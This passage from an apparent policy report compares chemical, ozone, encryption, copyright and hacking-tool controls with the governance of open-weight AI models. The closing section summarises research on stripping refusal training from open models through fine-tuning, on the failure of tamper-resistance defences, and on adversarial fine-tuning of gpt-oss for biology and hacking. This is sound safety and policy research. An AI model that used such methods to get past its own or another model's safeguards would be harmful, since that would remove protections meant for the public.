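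Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to direct inspections. Schedule 1 contains sarin, mustard agent and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Companies whose activities exceed certain thresholds report them to their government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For Schedule 3, the reporting threshold is 30 tonnes a year at one plant, and routine inspections begin above 200 tonnes. Members can add to the schedules, as they did in 2019 after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

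Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. At that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, although plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024). The host may conceal unrelated secrets, and the OPCW's Executive Council can, by a three-quarters vote, block a request it considers abusive. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

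The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest success was destroying stockpiles. Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, with OPCW inspectors verifying the work. The convention's best-known failure is Syria, which joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Wasil and colleagues note that the other members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights under the convention.

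A general-purpose criterion would be much harder to check for AI, because the chemical version relies on quantity. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of a nerve agent does not have to prove what the owner meant to do with it, because there is no innocent reason to have that much. The inspector could not infer an owner's plans from finding a thousand copies of a model.

#### What Aum Shinrikyo found hard

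The strongest argument for calling the chemical treaty futile rests on the sarin attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. In March 1995 they released it on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people by the usual count and sending more than 5,000 to hospital.

Aum Shinrikyo had no help from any government. The chemistry of sarin had been published decades earlier, and the group bought its ingredients through front companies. Japan had no law against making sarin until a month after the subway attack. Even before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, there was proof that determined private groups could ignore a treaty.

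Yet Aum's attacks also showed that chemical weapons remained hard to make and use even when the knowledge was public and the ingredients were for sale. The group had trained chemists, great wealth, and a religious status that made the police cautious. It spent millions of dollars on a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never worked properly. Neighbours complained of the smell, and police found sarin residue in the soil nearby. When a newspaper reported the residue in January 1995, Aum destroyed most of its stock. Its members made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, so it was impure, and they released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. Purer sarin, spread more effectively, would probably have killed far more people. The group's attempts at biological weapons had failed entirely.

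The convention was not yet in force when Aum attacked, so the case cannot show whether it would have stopped the group. But the convention was meant to fill the kind of gap the case exposed. Article VII requires each member to make the treaty's prohibitions a crime for everyone on its territory, so the police no longer need to wait for an attack. Japan ratified six months after the Tokyo attack, which also became an argument for ratification in the United States. The same rule could help with open-weight models, because it would apply to a person who passes on forbidden weights as well as to the company that published them. A government would still have to find that person, and copying weights causes no chemical leak that could lead the police to the right building.

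Like Aum, someone using an open-weight model to make a chemical weapon would still have to buy materials and build equipment, and both can attract attention. Much depends on how far the model could help an amateur with purification and dispersal, where Aum's chemists failed. Fraud and cyberattacks have no comparable physical stage, so Aum's example does not apply to them.

### Ozone: production, imports and exports

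The Montreal Protocol regulated a large and legitimate industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make plastic foam, and hundreds of millions of people owned products that contained them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

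Only a few dozen companies made them, however, and the American company DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output. The negotiators therefore left consumers alone and set limits for each country on two quantities, production and consumption. The protocol defines the second by a formula:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol calculates a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials don't need to count refrigerators and other products that contain the chemicals. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes, imports 10,000 and exports 30,000 has a consumption of 80,000 tonnes. Production excludes anything that a factory destroys or uses up entirely in making another chemical. The protocol also multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by how much ozone it destroys per tonne compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. This number is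 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon-1301, which is used in fire extinguishers. The weighting lets a country choose which chemicals within a group to cut first.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, the members tightened the limits, and industrial countries ended almost all production and consumption by 1996. Developing countries with low consumption had until 2010.

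Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If 20,000 of the 30,000 tonnes exported in the example went to non-members, the country's consumption would rise from 80,000 to 100,000 tonnes, so its companies had a reason to look for customers in member countries. The Multilateral Fund, which members set up in 1990, also helped. Through it, richer countries have paid developing ones more than $4 billion to convert factories and train technicians. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

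Substitutes made it affordable to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Households did not care which gas cooled their refrigerators, and DuPont could sell the replacements. Some replacements slightly harmed the ozone layer or warmed the climate, and the treaty's members later limited those too.

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors like the IAEA's. Governments report their own figures, and a committee of member countries deals with those that miss their targets, usually by offering help first. But scientists can measure the total independently, because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers,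 and by 2019 emissions had fallen.

The Montreal Protocol did not recall CFCs that were already in refrigerators and foam, and these have leaked for decades. They are the closest parallel in the three cases to model weights that people have already downloaded, but the stock of old CFCs shrinks every year, while the number of copies of a model can grow.

The consumption formula subtracts exports because a tonne of CFC that leaves the country is no longer there. The IAEA's accounts subtract a plant's shipments for the same reason. This subtraction doesn't work for model weights, because a company that sends a file of weights abroad still has the file. It does work for chips, so a government could calculate its stock of them from production, imports and exports, after allowing for smuggling and for chips that wear out.

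### Which features AI shares

The table compares open weights and frontier training with the features that helped each treaty. Its entries are general judgements.

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Ozone | Open weights | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few producers** | Yes, for enrichment and plutonium separation | No, thousands of chemical plants | Yes, a few dozen companies | Few first publishers of strong models, but anyone can copy them | Yes |
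| **Physical input** | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Precursors | The chemicals themselves | Only a computer to run the model | Chips and electricity |
| **Detectable production** | Mostly, though states have hidden plants | Partly, through reports, inspections and leaks | Yes, in the air as well as in reports | Publication yes, copying no | Large data centres yes, the work inside them much less |
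| **Substitutes** | Alliances, for security | Other weapons | Other gases | Closed models, for users who can send their data out | Smaller or older models, at a cost in ability |
| **Weak demand** | In most states | In most armies | For CFCs, though not for cooling | No | No |

The chemical weapons treaty is the most encouraging precedent for AI. Chemical weapons had many producers and common ingredients, yet the treaty's members destroyed their declared stockpiles. They did so partly because the weapons were of limited use to armies, since wind makes them unpredictable and masks make them less effective. An agreement restricting something the parties badly want would have to offer them much more in return.

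Frontier AI training looks easier to control than nuclear technology, judging by the number of producers. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield also thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. These counts give little indication of how quickly new suppliers could appear, and Belfield says his proposals would be much less useful if companies could spread training over many sites.

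The nuclear precedent is less favourable on detection. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that AI has no equivalent way of detecting harmful results in advance. In their example, a 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The objection matters less for a treaty that limits the size of training runs, though size is only a rough indicator of danger.

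### What three successes can show

The three treaties show that countries can control a technology after the knowledge of how to make it has spread, at least when making it still requires some physical step. All three covered technologies that required one, so these cases alone cannot show whether control depends on that step or is only easier with it.

People also choose these cases because they turned out well. Governments may have signed these agreements because the technology was manageable, as the earlier failure of talks on anti-satellite weapons suggests. The record looks worse with other agreements included. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear success, is under strain. In May 2026, AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear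 nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference had failed for the third time in a row.

Among treaties outside these three groups, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most relevant to open weights. Bacteria multiply, so a tiny sample can become a large stock, and counting material is of little use. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the convention, and note that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it feared exposing companies' secrets.

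The Biological Weapons Convention resembles a treaty on files that anyone can copy, but it is weak evidence that such a treaty must fail. Nobody was checking compliance when the Soviet Union broke the convention, so its cheating doesn't show how much a serious inspection system would have caught. Biological weapons also require laboratories and are difficult to spread, as Aum Shinrikyo discovered. Someone who downloads model weights faces neither obstacle until they try to cause harm in the physical world.

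## How controls fared on encryption, copyrighted files and hacking tools

Governments have tried for decades to control things that, like model weights, people can copy for free. Until 2000, the United States used export rules to limit the spread of encryption software. Two 1996 copyright treaties covered music and films online, and later agreements covered hacking tools. None of these efforts stopped the copying, but several changed what most people used and what companies could sell.

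### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until the 1970s, armed forces and spies were almost the only people working on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. A year later the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key and a public design.

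The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to control cryptography research. Diffie and Landau call this a dramatic failure in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. The agency hoped an advisory committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors submit papers voluntarily. Foley (2019) writes in *Regulating Contested Reality* that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying arms-export rules to publications was unconstitutional. Foreign companies could therefore build their own versions of DES.

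Controls on finished products worked much better. The government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed an individual licence for each export. Diffie and Landau explain that this also weakened the products Americans bought at home. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling a second, stronger version at home was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting less than the best. Under a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and a leading software maker, companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits.

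At the time, a personal computer could find a 40-bit key by trial and error in about a month. The same machine would have needed 65,536 months, or more than 5,000 years, to find a 56-bit key. Even 40-bit keys frustrated mass surveillance, because an agency scanning millions of messages has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to keep each one. But the government could still decrypt any particular message it chose.

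#### PGP and the courts

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people protect their e-mail with strong encryption. Copies posted on American sites soon appeared abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reported that critics considered the law unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide.

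The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Zimmermann took advantage of this by publishing PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book that readers could scan back into a computer. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone might find in a library. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and released a working program.

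Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court when he wanted to publish an encryption program online. In August 1997 a federal judge held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the panel's reasons were that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants could not appeal to a judge. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the panel after the government relaxed the rules. Karn lost his case in 1996, but another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

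American courts therefore never settled whether the government may license the publication of code. Bernstein's argument would probably be weaker for model weights. The panel protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody uses a list of billions of weights for that.

#### The 1998 agreement and its collapse

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 1998 it had 33 members, and its rules exempted mass-market software, including encryption. The US Commerce Department called this a "significant loophole" in a statement published in *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (USIS Washington File, 1998). That December the members agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits and to lift controls on most products with keys of 56 bits or fewer. A few months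 earlier, campaigners had built a machine that cracked a 56-bit key in under three days.

The agreement left large gaps. The Canadian Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Notice to Exporters* (1998) notes that public-domain software remained exempt and that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it. Each government also decided for itself which licences to grant. In the same notice, the department promised a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits, which largely cancelled the new limit for Canadian exporters.

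European governments then lost interest in helping Washington. Reports that American and British agencies had used a surveillance network called ECHELON for commercial spying persuaded many of them that their citizens and companies needed strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners. After Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, extended mass-market treatment to longer keys.

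The United States had already relaxed its encryption controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries, usually after a technical review. Anyone could post open-source code without review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exports to seven countries remained banned.

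#### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of its fifty years. Diffie had fought the controls and helped invent the technology they restricted, so his concession that they worked carries some weight. A 1998 industry study, quoted in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), found "no discernible impact on national security". These judgements concern different effects, since the controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products used by millions of people but did not keep strong algorithms from foreign governments or determined individuals.

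American controls on encryption exports gave way partly because the internet created a demand for secure payments. By June 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, and a study found these as good on average as American ones. Open-source programmers around the world were also harder to regulate than a single manufacturer. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

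The encryption controls also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and devices still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. Attackers could force them to use these keys, then break the keys within hours. Kehl and colleagues blame this directly on the decision to make weaker encryption for foreigners.

### Copyrighted music and films

In December 1996 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted two treaties for the internet: the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty. The treaties require governments to give authors, performers and record companies the exclusive right to make their work available online, and to provide legal remedies against people who break copy protection. The United States implemented the treaties with a 1998 law that bans tools for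 defeating copy protection. The law also shields websites from liability for their users' uploads if they promptly remove infringing files when the owner complains.

The ban on breaking copy protection did little to stop copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped release DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. An American court barred a hacker magazine from posting it, but a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, and copies remained easy to find. Once one person had removed the protection from a film, everyone else could share the unprotected copy. Likewise, once someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, others can share the modified version.

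Legal action against companies had much more effect. Napster, which launched in 1999, let tens of millions of people swap songs but kept a central index on its own computers, so American courts could force it to stop in 2001. Its successors had no central index, and the record industry turned to suing individuals, bringing cases against roughly 35,000 Americans before abandoning the approach in 2008. Apple's iTunes store and then Spotify offered licensed music that was easier to use than illegal downloads. By the industry's own figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, American recorded-music revenue was $14.6 billion in 1999, about $7 billion in 2014 and more than $17 billion in 2023, mostly from streaming. No one can say how much of the recovery came from enforcement rather than convenience.

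Studies of site blocking isolate the effect of enforcement better. The economists Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang examined three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely used them. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other pirate sites or got around the block, and legal viewing did not rise. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and the affected users increased their use of paid streaming services by 7% to 12%. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had a similar effect.

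Takedowns have also had mixed results. German police shut the popular pirate streaming site kino.to in 2011. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that piracy dropped only briefly and that few users switched to licensed services. They also found that the pirate market was then split among more sites, which made another raid less useful. The tracking company MUSO counted more than 200 billion visits to pirate sites worldwide in 2024.

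### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added surveillance technology to their control list, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that evades a device's defences to extract data or run outside instructions. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that the members controlled the systems, software and technology for generating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself, so the controls targeted the seller's control console rather than the code on a victim's phone.

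This distinction failed when governments wrote it into law. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed an American version covering equipment and software "specially designed" for these purposes, and researchers objected that it covered their own work. People who look for security flaws usually prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that researchers and people who sell exploits use the same tools, and that the only difference is the price. It also thought the American proposal went further than Wassenaar required, and noted that Britain's rules did not try to control exploits themselves.

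Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the wording was vague and too broad and would damage American companies that defend against attacks. Others feared that someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's software could not immediately report it, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. The legal complications were already having an effect in 2015, when HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of them.

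The bureau dropped its proposal and the United States went back to Wassenaar. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. The American rules took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The entry had some effect on sellers. Italy revoked the broad export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of its competitor FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But much of the industry operated from countries outside the arrangement, notably Israel, which runs its own licensing system and approved many controversial sales.

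Export licences could not protect against theft. In July 2015 intruders published Hacking Team's internal files, and within days criminals were using one of the company's exploits. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had tried to keep secret and now had no way to get back. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry worm used the exploit to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world.

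### Making conduct a crime

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, relies on criminal law. Its members, now about 80 states, must outlaw breaking into computers, intercepting data and damaging systems. Article 6 also requires them to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program designed mainly for such offences, but only when the person intends it for crime. The article excludes authorised testing, which spared researchers much of the trouble that the Wassenaar entry caused them. Members also help each other collect evidence, since the attacker, the victim and the server are often in different countries.

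Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings studied how this kind of policing affected "booter" services, which for a few dollars will flood a website with traffic until it fails. When the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018 and arrested some of the operators, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Shutting down single services had shorter effects, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. The tools survived, but buyers depended on sellers, whom the police could find because they had to advertise.

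Some states, including Russia, never joined the Budapest Convention, and ransomware gangs have long worked from Russia with little fear of arrest. Russia instead campaigned for a United Nations treaty. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Its article on the misuse of tools is similar to the Budapest Convention's, but it gives states wider powers to share electronic evidence in cases of serious crime. Human rights groups and security researchers fear that governments will use those powers against dissidents and that the protection for honest research is too weak.

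Both conventions also require members to criminalise possessing and distributing material that shows the sexual abuse of children, though states can opt out of parts of this. No other digital file faces such broad legal condemnation, so this case is a rough guide to what a ban on possession can achieve under the best conditions. Police can prosecute collectors without proving that they shared anything, and major platforms automatically compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, says Britain hosted 18% of what it knew of in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. The ban has made the images riskier to keep and harder to come across by accident, but the material moved to hosts in other countries and to hidden networks, and the foundation still confirms hundreds of thousands of web pages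 containing it each year.

### How far this carries over to model weights

In all of these cases, controls on people who held copies were widely evaded, while controls on identifiable sellers, hosts and criminals had a partial effect. The main publishers of strong open models are also identifiable. But encryption differs from model weights in ways that make it an imperfect guide.

Strong encryption spread through copying and also through independent work. A competent programmer abroad could read a description of a cipher and write a version that ran on any computer. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model from a published paper alone, because training also requires chips and money. The encryption record therefore understates states' ability to control a model whose weights have not been released. Encryption is a much closer comparison for a model whose weights are public, and file size does little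 to prevent copying. A 10-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection, not much longer than a single song took over a dial-up modem in 1999.

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and its opponents in government feared losing the ability to listen in. Banks, retailers and civil liberties groups could argue, largely correctly, that the controls made users less safe. A government restricting a model that could help someone make a pathogen would have a stronger case. It would still face a similar coalition if the rule also covered ordinary models, because open weights have defensive uses and large commercial value. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software showed that a rule aimed at attackers can easily restrict defenders too when both use the same tools.

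Copyright enforcement had an easier goal. A film studio largely succeeds if it persuades nine in ten viewers to pay, because the remaining pirate does it little harm. The copyright record is therefore a better guide to AI harms that grow with total use, such as fraud or fake intimate images, than to harms that require only one copy of a model. Enforcement worked best when it covered many sites at once and a legal alternative was available.

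The record on hacking tools is a limited guide to open-weight models, because a leaked exploit loses much of its value once people repair the flaw, while advice on making a pathogen stays dangerous.

International coordination may be the hardest part to repeat. Gomes doubts that any country could contain open weights by acting alone, and the encryption controls failed partly because allies stopped cooperating. The states that did cooperate were mostly allies or friendly governments. China, where several leading publishers of open-weight models are based, has never belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the arrangement could not limit what those companies release.

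## Experiments on removing and preserving safeguards in open models

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments to test the claim that anyone can modify an open-weight model. They have studied both removing refusals, so that the model answers requests its developer trained it to turn down, and adding abilities the model lacked. Removing refusals is cheap, but adding an ability is harder, and how hard depends on what the developer left out.

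### Removing refusals

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests only after pre-training, which leaves most of its earlier knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compared fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that hardly change. Someone who fine-tunes the model again can undo its training to refuse.

In a study published in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. Training on ten harmful examples undid its safeguards for less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened both models' refusals.

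Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TamperBench*. They modified 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights, in nine ways, some malicious and some well-meaning. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge exam. They graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full, specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

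The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, one of Alibaba's Qwen models appeared very dangerous even though its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model that gets most answers wrong is of little use to a criminal, even if it complies with every request.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, but less than malicious fine-tuning did. It left the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

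Larger models were no more resistant in the same team's preliminary tests. After the same malicious change, Llama 3 scored 0.93 in its 70-billion-weight version and 0.83 in its 8-billion-weight version. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest model the team tested, so few people could repeat the experiment on it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much compute and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

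But Tse and colleagues point out that one such actor may be enough, because ordinary users can then download the version without safeguards. This already happens with smaller models. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were released in August 2025.

Open models comply with some harmful requests even when no one has modified them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a new family of open models, describes a test of four models (K2-Horizon, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on 194 openly malicious requests to carry out tasks as agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as answering questions. The models fully refused between 58% and 72% of the requests. Counting partial refusals, they stayed below the testers' threshold for usable help in 66% to 77% of cases.

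### Trying to make refusals permanent

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that surround a closed one, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. They reported that the safeguards survived long attacks, measured in steps, which are small adjustments of the weights made after each batch of examples.

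Other researchers then tested the method and were less impressed. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues later found that it lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge exam, compared with 45% for the unprotected version.

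Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, including this one, to three models. No defended model withstood their strongest attacks without losing much of its ability. A defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened attack that used few steps and little harmful data. Against the full attack, every version of Booster they tried left a score of at least 0.82. The inventors may well have been right about the attacks they tried, but a real attacker can try others.

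*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing defences often claim they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but in tests by outsiders the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Methods meant to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject have done no better. Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge.

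In their review, Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome enough. Four of the co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's 2025 overview covers the same five kinds of safeguard as the review: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models by tampering with them, releasing models in stages, and tracing modified versions. The review gives its authors' opinions and does not commit the British government to a policy.

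### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom also work at the institute, tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker would have nothing to uncover. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They trained one on all of this text. For the others, they used a list of keywords to find and remove documents related to biological weapons. In one case, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents before the researchers decided what to remove. The strictest filter removed about one document in twelve. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the compute that training did.

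The researchers tested the models with exam questions about areas of biology related to weapons-making, rather than on instructions for making weapons. They assumed that a model without this background could not help much with a weapon. On the original exam, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

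The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the exam, and their general knowledge did not decline. They then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood.

Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. They also gave the models an "open-book" exam, where each question came with a passage containing the answer. The table shows which defences held.

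| Defence | Long fine-tuning on relevant papers | Open-book questions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering** | Held | Failed | Failed |
| **Circuit breaking** | Failed | Held | Failed |
| **Filtering and circuit breaking** | Held | Held | Failed |

It is unclear how much the open-book failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. But a model that could search thousands of papers and combine what it found would be more useful than one that answers a question about a single passage. People search less well for information on subjects they don't know, and Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

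Ten thousand training steps also cost little. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Good training material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that the dataset they used and its exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A state with its own weapons scientists would have less difficulty than an amateur. The researchers also say that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such material relates to the damage it can do.

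Their models were small and weak by current standards, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. Larger models may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other teams removed rude and hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking is another difficult case, because attacking a computer system takes much the same knowledge as defending it, and a filter could easily remove both.

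### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's best training methods, which most attackers would not have.

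Removing refusals was again the easy part. The researchers fine-tuned the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities.

In biology, the researchers then trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. On one test that required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

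The researchers compared the altered model with two groups of existing models. The first was OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

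The second group was three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally slightly better than all three in biology. In the SecureBio tests it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, another open model matched or came close to gpt-oss as released.

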